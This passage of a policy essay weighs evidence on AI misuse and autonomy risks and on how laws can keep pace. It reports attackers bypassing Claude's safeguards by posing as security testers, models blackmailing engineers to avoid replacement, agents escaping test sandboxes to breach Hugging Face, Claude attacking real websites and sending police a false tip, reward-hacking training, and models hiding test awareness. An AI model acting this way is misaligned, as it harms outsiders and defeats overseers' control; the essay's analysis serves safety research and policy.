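Even so, the possible harm is large enough to matter. If the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, that means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. This is a good reason to require disclosure and start preparing safeguards, but it does not justify blocking a model, because such a forecast doesn't show which model would be responsible or how it would cause the harm.

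### How all three results can be right

If 150 people who had never looked under the bonnet of a car received an excellent repair manual, few of them would rebuild a gearbox within eight weeks, even if the manual answered every question in a mechanic's exam. Their city could still end up with more home-repaired cars, because some of the manual's other readers already have tools and know how to use them.

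A virology test measures what the model knows. The laboratory trial measured whether beginners could get that knowledge from the model, recognise mistakes and do the laboratory work themselves. The outbreak forecasts also depended on how many people would try, what skills they already had, and how often laboratories would accidentally release a pathogen. AI can therefore do very well on the test and make little difference in the trial, yet still add to the risk of an epidemic.

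This also explains why forecasters did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. With that fivefold uplift, their median forecast of the chance of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates more directly how uplift could affect risk. It supposes that AI causes a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helps significantly with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that even a small uplift could matter.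 Hong and colleagues could not quite rule out a 10-point increase on their easier tasks. At the upper end of their margin of error, about 17% of the AI group would have succeeded, almost 11 points more than the internet group.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. The company found that Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below the CB-2 threshold, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

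In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, this time with more detailed evidence. According to the system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, people used the model on two difficult scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in one group and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were and to cite only loosely relevant research.

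The time saved had nearly doubled in less than two months, but the plans were still poor. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

The threshold has also changed, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such people significant uplift, which could have been enough to meet the old threshold. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but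 it made it while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

For known weapons, the evidence is strong enough to justify required safeguards. Anthropic treats its own models as dangerous without them, and its safeguards already work at scale. For new weapons, the evidence supports outside testing, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and judged its own models against it, but the evidence does not yet support blocking a release.

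There are also signs that people are trying to misuse the models. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed the company's account before publication and called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Such attempts do not show how much the models would have helped, but they weaken the argument that nobody would try, which strengthens the case for safeguards and for reporting attempts to the government.

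### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence about cyberattacks can come from the attacks themselves. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, in September 2025 to try to break into the computers of about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), and Anthropic banned the accounts.

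The attackers got around Claude's safety training by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, people split the attack into separate tasks for the AI agents.

The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work that AI did, which is different from uplift. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which might have broken into the same organisations without AI, but more slowly or with more staff. Most of what the public knows about the campaign also comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used.

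The campaign supports requiring companies to report incidents and monitor for misuse, since Anthropic found the attackers through monitoring. It is a poor argument for blocking a model, because a state that lost access to Claude could use another company's model or build its own tools.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. The company stood to benefit from appearing to have built something extraordinary, so outside tests mattered more than usual.

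In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the model "a step up" from earlier ones. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises in which a tester hides text in a computer system and the model has to break in to find it. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, taking it over completely in 3 of 10 attempts. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated company had no security staff or monitoring to respond to the attack.

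A month later, AISI tested a newer version. It took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 attempts it completed a second simulation that no model had completed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI also had to keep raising its estimate of how fast AI's cyber abilities were growing. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that these abilities doubled every eight months, or nearly tripled in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

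Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is a reasonable objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it makes the wider danger more worrying, because a safeguard at one company would not contain an ability that two companies already had.

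These tests justify compulsory outside testing before release, and they probably also justify requiring safeguards for any model that performs as well as those tested. AISI tested specific models, had no product to sell, and used tests that resembled a real attack. Blocking a model, as the US government temporarily did with Anthropic's in June 2026, requires more evidence. The most useful addition would be a test in which defenders respond to the attack.

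Later models have improved in smaller steps. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known software flaws, Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without that approval through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. The general public can use a more restricted version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic has already loosened those restrictions, so Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

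### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws are a case in which AI helped to find a serious hole in widely used software. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits the discovery to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent.

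Attackers quickly tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw. Security companies had recorded millions of attempts by 22 October, and more than 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable a day later, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. At that point, no security company had confirmed a successful attack.

The first well-documented successful attacks came on 24 October. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that intruders ran commands on three decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to be unusually easy to break into. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of those used in real attacks, but the listing does not show how many websites had been compromised.

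Accounts of the damage differ. According to the security company Hacktron's timeline in *PHP2Shell*, Amazon's cloud division described the flaws as broadly exploited as early as 21 October. But Clubic reports that the attacks Amazon's researchers had seen since 17 October used tools that seemed unable to succeed. Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying the exploit was ravaging servers, but the headline gave no number. Attackers did eventually get in, but there is no good public evidence of mass compromise.

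The episode is strong evidence that AI can help find dangerous flaws in old, widely used software. It is much weaker evidence of misuse, because researchers used AI to find the flaws and the maintainers then fixed them. Much of the remaining danger came from neglect. According to Tom's Hardware, 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, and the team responsible for the language had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. On the ladder of rules, the episode supports disclosure at most. It is a better argument for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, starting with funding for the people who maintain such software.

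### Two dangers, two kinds of evidence

Testers can attack a copy of a company's network as often as they like without hurting anyone. Real cyberattacks are also frequent, and most do limited damage, so governments can learn from them and try again. This is why AISI could revise its estimates twice within months, while the laboratory trial in biology took more than a year to set up.

Only a catastrophe would settle whether AI could help someone cause one with biological weapons, so the evidence has to come from substitutes for a real attack. Each substitute leaves room to argue that a real attack would be different. The attempts that Anthropic stopped are an exception, but they are evidence of intent more than of ability.

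A law that required equally strong evidence for both dangers would tend to regulate cyberattacks first because they are easier to study, even if biological weapons could kill far more people.

The evidence on biology has the advantage of being specific, so a company can block detailed help with known biological weapons and inconvenience fairly few customers. The evidence of ability is stronger in cybersecurity, but the remedy is less clear because an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program. Hugging Face ran into this problem during the breach of July 2026.

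### What would change people's minds

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful test for people who doubt that AI increases biological risk. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, a trial the size of the first would detect the difference more than 90% of the time. After seeing the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If independent researchers ran the trial and found a much higher figure, it would be hard to dismiss as a company's marketing.

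It would take a larger study to reassure people who worry about misuse. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The participants would also need enough practice to get the best out of the models. Even a clear null result would apply only to novices. People could still reasonably worry about trained biologists, who have less to learn and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. The METR author thinks trials with teams of experts are possible but considerably harder to run, and wants work on them to begin now.

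Sceptics could fairly ask for evidence of a serious cyberattack in which investigators showed that AI had done something the attackers could not have done themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that even lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible for them a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Confirmation from victims or the police would be stronger evidence than the company's word, as would a test in which a model took over a well-defended network while its security team was trying to stop it.

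People who worry about misuse should worry less if defenders start to run out of flaws to fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has spent 2026 looking for bugs with a series of Claude models. In a statement about Mythos 5.2 that appeared in Help Net Security, a Mozilla engineer said each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. But Mythos 5.2 still scored about twice as high as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of how many vulnerabilities it found, so Firefox still has flaws to fix.

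## How strong is the evidence about autonomous behaviour?

When people misuse an AI system, they supply the harmful intention, so researchers only have to show that the system would help them. For autonomy risk, researchers have to show both that a system is able to do serious harm by itself and that it is disposed to, meaning it would do so in some situation it is likely to encounter. Constructed tests mostly measure disposition and are furthest from the real risk. Timed tasks measure ability. Real incidents involve both, though it is often hard to tell how much of each.

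### The blackmail tests

In the best-known constructed tests, Claude blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several developers in imaginary companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails. According to Anthropic's highlights, reposted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, each model had only a harmless business goal. Its imaginary company then either planned to replace it or changed direction in a way that conflicted with that goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against their company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

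Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of the original blackmail scenario, in which emails implied that Claude Opus 4 would soon go offline and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios.

Critics rightly call the scenes contrived. The researchers put the blackmail material in the model's inbox and closed off its other options, so the 96% rate is almost no guide to how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. After studying AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR attributed bad behaviour in toy scenarios to artificial incentives and saw no sign of long-term power-seeking goals, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

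Anthropic answers that constructed cases make an abstract danger concrete. Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can measure similar failures in other models and build safeguards. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make the rates meaningful. Engineers know from real accidents how the results of crash tests, which are also contrived, relate to deaths on the road, but nobody has comparable figures for blackmail by AI.

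Anthropic now blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. That is encouraging, but the scenario has been widely known since 2025, so a newer model might recognise it.

### How long agents can work alone

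To do great harm by itself, an AI system would have to carry out long tasks without help. METR measures this ability with the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR paid people to complete software tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

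GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every seven months. In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, was 12 hours. At the earlier doubling rate, that increase would have taken about 15 months, or about seven if GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon was at the top of its range.

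METR then began to run out of hard tasks, and noted in January 2026 that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks it had. By March, the best agents had a horizon of more than two days, which was about the longest the tasks could measure. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and could not. The measure has therefore become least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most.

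Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours but weaker objections to the trend, because an error in the human times would affect every model that did the same tasks. A larger problem is that software tasks with a correct answer are unlike the conduct people fear, such as an agent running for weeks without its developer's knowledge.

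METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to assess directly whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", in which they operate without permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not to make them robust. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) adds that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

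By November, METR was less sure how much time remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Four researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic produced METR's accompanying estimate that AI progress there had roughly doubled in pace. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

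### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach is the strongest public evidence so far because nobody staged it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and ran the agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents began escaping that environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, perhaps including solutions, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. The model behind most of this was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

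The agents did real but limited harm. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Dubach (2026) adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached one database and five customer datasets, which seemed related to the tests. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it shipped. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

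Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders shut the server down, fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

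Many AI safety researchers regard the breach as a failure of alignment, while most cybersecurity practitioners blame poor security. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a sequel to the 2025 essay, takes a position in between. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the breach, but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. It also argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

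Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and recently led safety at the US government's main AI agency, is more alarmed. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. Those are very large differences, because they separate an agent that breaks rules to finish its task from one that seeks power. But the harm at Hugging Face did not depend on which kind of agent caused it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two sceptics of AI doom, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition but still considers the case a reason for concern.

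### Claude on real websites

The breach prompted Anthropic to search its records. It found that Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

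According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the incidents were hard to find. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while preparing records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that, in a letter to Congress, the company blamed the configuration error and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew the denial. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that, in its analysis of 31 August, Anthropic identified recklessness and motivated reasoning as two possible faults in the models themselves. In motivated reasoning, a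 model explains away evidence that contradicts its first assumption, which in this case was that it was in a simulation.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a larger set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved US government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after a public analysis tool there returned an error. Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee. An unreleased model submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy.

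Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but in one case it took more than two months to find the error. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, told the police on 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

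In most of these cases, the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped, which Anthropic calls persistence. Many began with an unclear or impossible task, as did the first sign of trouble at OpenAI, in May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not reach. Ordinary remedies might therefore help, such as removing impossible tasks and teaching models to report that they are stuck. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. When it tried its new safeguards on the cases it had reported, they blocked every one.

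### Why the evidence is hard to turn into a rule

These incidents are specific enough to support rules about a model's surroundings. A law could require several independent barriers around a test environment, live monitoring, and a deadline for telling the victims. A rule about the model itself is much harder to write. A company can't simply block the behaviour, as it can block help with biological weapons, because filling in a form or running a command on a server is an agent's normal work. Whether such an action is harmful depends on whose server it is and what the user wanted.

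A model's disposition can also change whenever its developer trains it further. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which a model could earn a reward by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack other people's systems and alter its own reward. It had not behaved comparably before the training. Anthropic had also found cheating, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the training environments it was using. Given the experiment's results, a regulator could inspect the training tasks, but Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment. A certificate of good behaviour could also be out of date after the next round of training.

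Models are getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the difficulty. METR warned in March 2026 that this might weaken the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of test awareness and concealment that did not always show in its answers. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. The models in the four break-ins seem to have done this, and so treated real companies as part of the exercise. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

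### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to argue that its own models are safe enough. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It listed the models' awareness of being tested among the weaknesses of its case. It also raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of how Mythos 5 behaved in tests, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one experiment with several agents competing in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

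METR published its opinion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

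Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

For a regulator, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself. A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, even if its disposition does not change. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's favourable verdict a year later applied to much more capable models and rested mainly on the remaining limits to their capabilities, which are shrinking as models improve. The two verdicts therefore do not establish a growing record of safety.

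### Will small failures give warning?

The main disagreement about autonomy risk is whether smaller failures that people could learn from would come before a catastrophe. If they would, governments can wait for those failures and tighten the rules as they appear. Waiting would not work if the most dangerous systems behaved well until nobody could stop them, because governments would get the evidence too late to act on it.

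People who expect warning signs before AI becomes seriously dangerous can cite most of the record so far. Models cheated clumsily and blackmailed fictional engineers long before anyone thought they could threaten a country. Developers run each model millions of times, so even rare bad behaviour should show up somewhere. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defends the industry's practice of releasing models and learning from the results. He argues that if people have now learned that going much further is too dangerous, they learned it through that practice. Miles Brundage, who once helped popularise the practice, replies that releasing a model with known flaws speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes both.

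The opposing argument is that a capable model could have reason to hide its goals. If it had a goal its developer would reject, and understood that the developer would retrain it on discovering the goal, it would serve that goal best by behaving well for as long as people could still correct it. Training might accidentally encourage this. Christiano reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, an AI takeover would be about as likely as not. That forecast is extreme even among people who worry about such risks. Mother Jones found that most of them expect the gravest risks in a few years and do not consider them inevitable.

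Both sides could be right about different failures. A careless model makes small errors that warn of larger ones, but a model that was hiding something would try to avoid leaving such signs. The incidents of 2026 mostly look like carelessness. They are a good warning of worse carelessness, and Amodei cited one of them when he called for a slowdown in September, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could be hiding anything.

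Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI had its first sign of trouble almost eight weeks before it understood what its agents had done. Regulating in response to warnings therefore depends on companies noticing them and passing them on, as well as on warning signs appearing in the models' behaviour.

Some findings would strengthen the case for expecting warnings. Researchers can train a harmful disposition into a model and ask a second team, which doesn't know what they did, to find it. If such teams nearly always succeeded, even with the most capable models, hidden misalignment would be less worrying. From its experience with similar experiments, Anthropic concluded only that severe hidden misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". The case would also be stronger if incidents grew worse gradually, and if one model's faults reliably predicted the next model's.

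The more pessimistic view would gain support if a model that had passed every test failed seriously in real use, with no smaller incident beforehand. Proof that models behave markedly worse when they fail to recognise a test would also support it, as would proof that training had removed obvious misconduct but left subtler misconduct in place. The hidden signals in Mythos Preview are mixed evidence, because the model's answers did not always reveal them, but the researchers found them before giving outsiders access to the model.

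Pessimists also have to say what evidence would reassure them. If they treat bad behaviour as confirming their fear and good behaviour as possible deception, no observation could change their minds. Good behaviour in tests should count as some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how often the model detects that it is being tested.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful disposition, which it shows in a test if and only if it doesn't recognise the test. If such a model has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, it has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests in a series. Passing them all then lowers the probability that the model has the disposition from 10% to about 1.3%. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each test, it has about an 82% chance of passing all 20, and doing so lowers the probability only to about 8.3%. If it recognises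 every test, passing any number of them leaves the probability at 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a regulator should ask how realistic the tests were before asking how many the model passed.

Records of real use avoid some of this problem, because real tasks give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. They are still subject to the rule of three, and they reveal only what someone has looked for. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is probably the most thorough made public. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, so the result depends partly on the judgement of the system under investigation.

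## Can laws be revised as fast as the evidence changes?

METR thinks the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause one. If so, a rule that suits today's models may not suit their replacements a few months later. Legislatures rarely work that fast, so some laws let an official or an agency revise a rule without a new statute. These laws differ in who must act before a rule changes and in what happens to the rule if nobody acts.

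### Letting an agency move the number

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties. The European Commission can raise or lower that number through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six. The FRONTIER Act would allow its threshold to be raised but not lowered.

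The Commission's AI Office can also designate a smaller model individually. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, California legislators considered a weaker version of this power for SB 53 but dropped it. The attorney general would have told the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but extending SB 53 to them would have required a new law.

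Moving the computation threshold by a factor of ten greatly changes how many models it covers. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The three did not include Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments a month earlier. Either Anthropic used less computation than that or outsiders couldn't tell how much it had used, so a regulator would need developers' own figures to judge where to set the threshold.

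A number written into a statute can go out of date before the statute takes effect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of SB 1047's $100 million cutoff for training costs. Four months after Newsom vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost, including earlier experiments, was probably much higher, but the bill's definition would still have looked obsolete.

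New York's legislators responded with a draft of the RAISE Act that covered cheap models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS points out that the next small and dangerous model might come from some other technique. The final law omits the provision on distillation.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition regularly. They acknowledge that this has drawbacks. Companies can't plan around a definition that officials may change. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups that the bill would never reach them. Voters also have less control over an agency than over a legislature, and in the United States a very broad grant of power may be unconstitutional.

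Some parts of a flexible law may still be rigid. The AI Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and the Commission can't change that. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has made a new one, with a full set of duties, or only a new version of the old one. An agency also has to use the power it does have. The Commission can change the threshold, but more than two years after the act came into force, it is still 10^25.

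### Reviews and expiry dates

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer still make sense. The department must look at technical developments, thresholds used elsewhere, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. But it can only make recommendations, so the definitions stay in force unless the legislature changes them.

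The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to check once a year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, and the list of banned practices. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself unless the European Parliament or the Council vetoes the change, but adding a ban requires new legislation. A broader evaluation of the act takes place only every four years.

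An expiry date reverses the default, because the rule lapses if the legislature does nothing. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used one in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft they released in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office mentions expiry, after three years, only for the clause that overrides state laws on developing AI models. But according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal duties to publish safety information and undergo outside audits would lapse at the same time.

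This design is better than it may seem, because companies would lose their protection from state laws on the same day that safety advocates lost the federal duties, so both would have a reason to negotiate a replacement. Auditors would report every six months, which would give the two sides findings to discuss. Congress might have four or five rounds of reports by then, allowing for the time needed to license the auditors.

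Critics worry about what happens in the meantime. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks Congress should not pass it as written. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so he fears the country would be left with a 2026 framework indefinitely while the models improved.

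That risk has since shrunk. The sponsors split the draft into several bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite of the safety bill that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could then keep raising their standards while Congress decided whether to raise its own.

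### From principles to detailed rules

A legislature can also avoid frequent revision by writing general principles instead of specific rules. The principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" will not go out of date, but a rule requiring a particular test might within a year. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Specific rules are easier to enforce and tell companies what to do, but they age quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new circumstances and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would make the public safer, but they are harder to enforce and leave companies unsure how to comply.

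Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and making them more specific as knowledge improves. Some requirements can become specific sooner than others. A rule on protecting model weights could be detailed already, because companies have long experience with computer security, while a rule on sabotage by AI systems might have to stay general for years.

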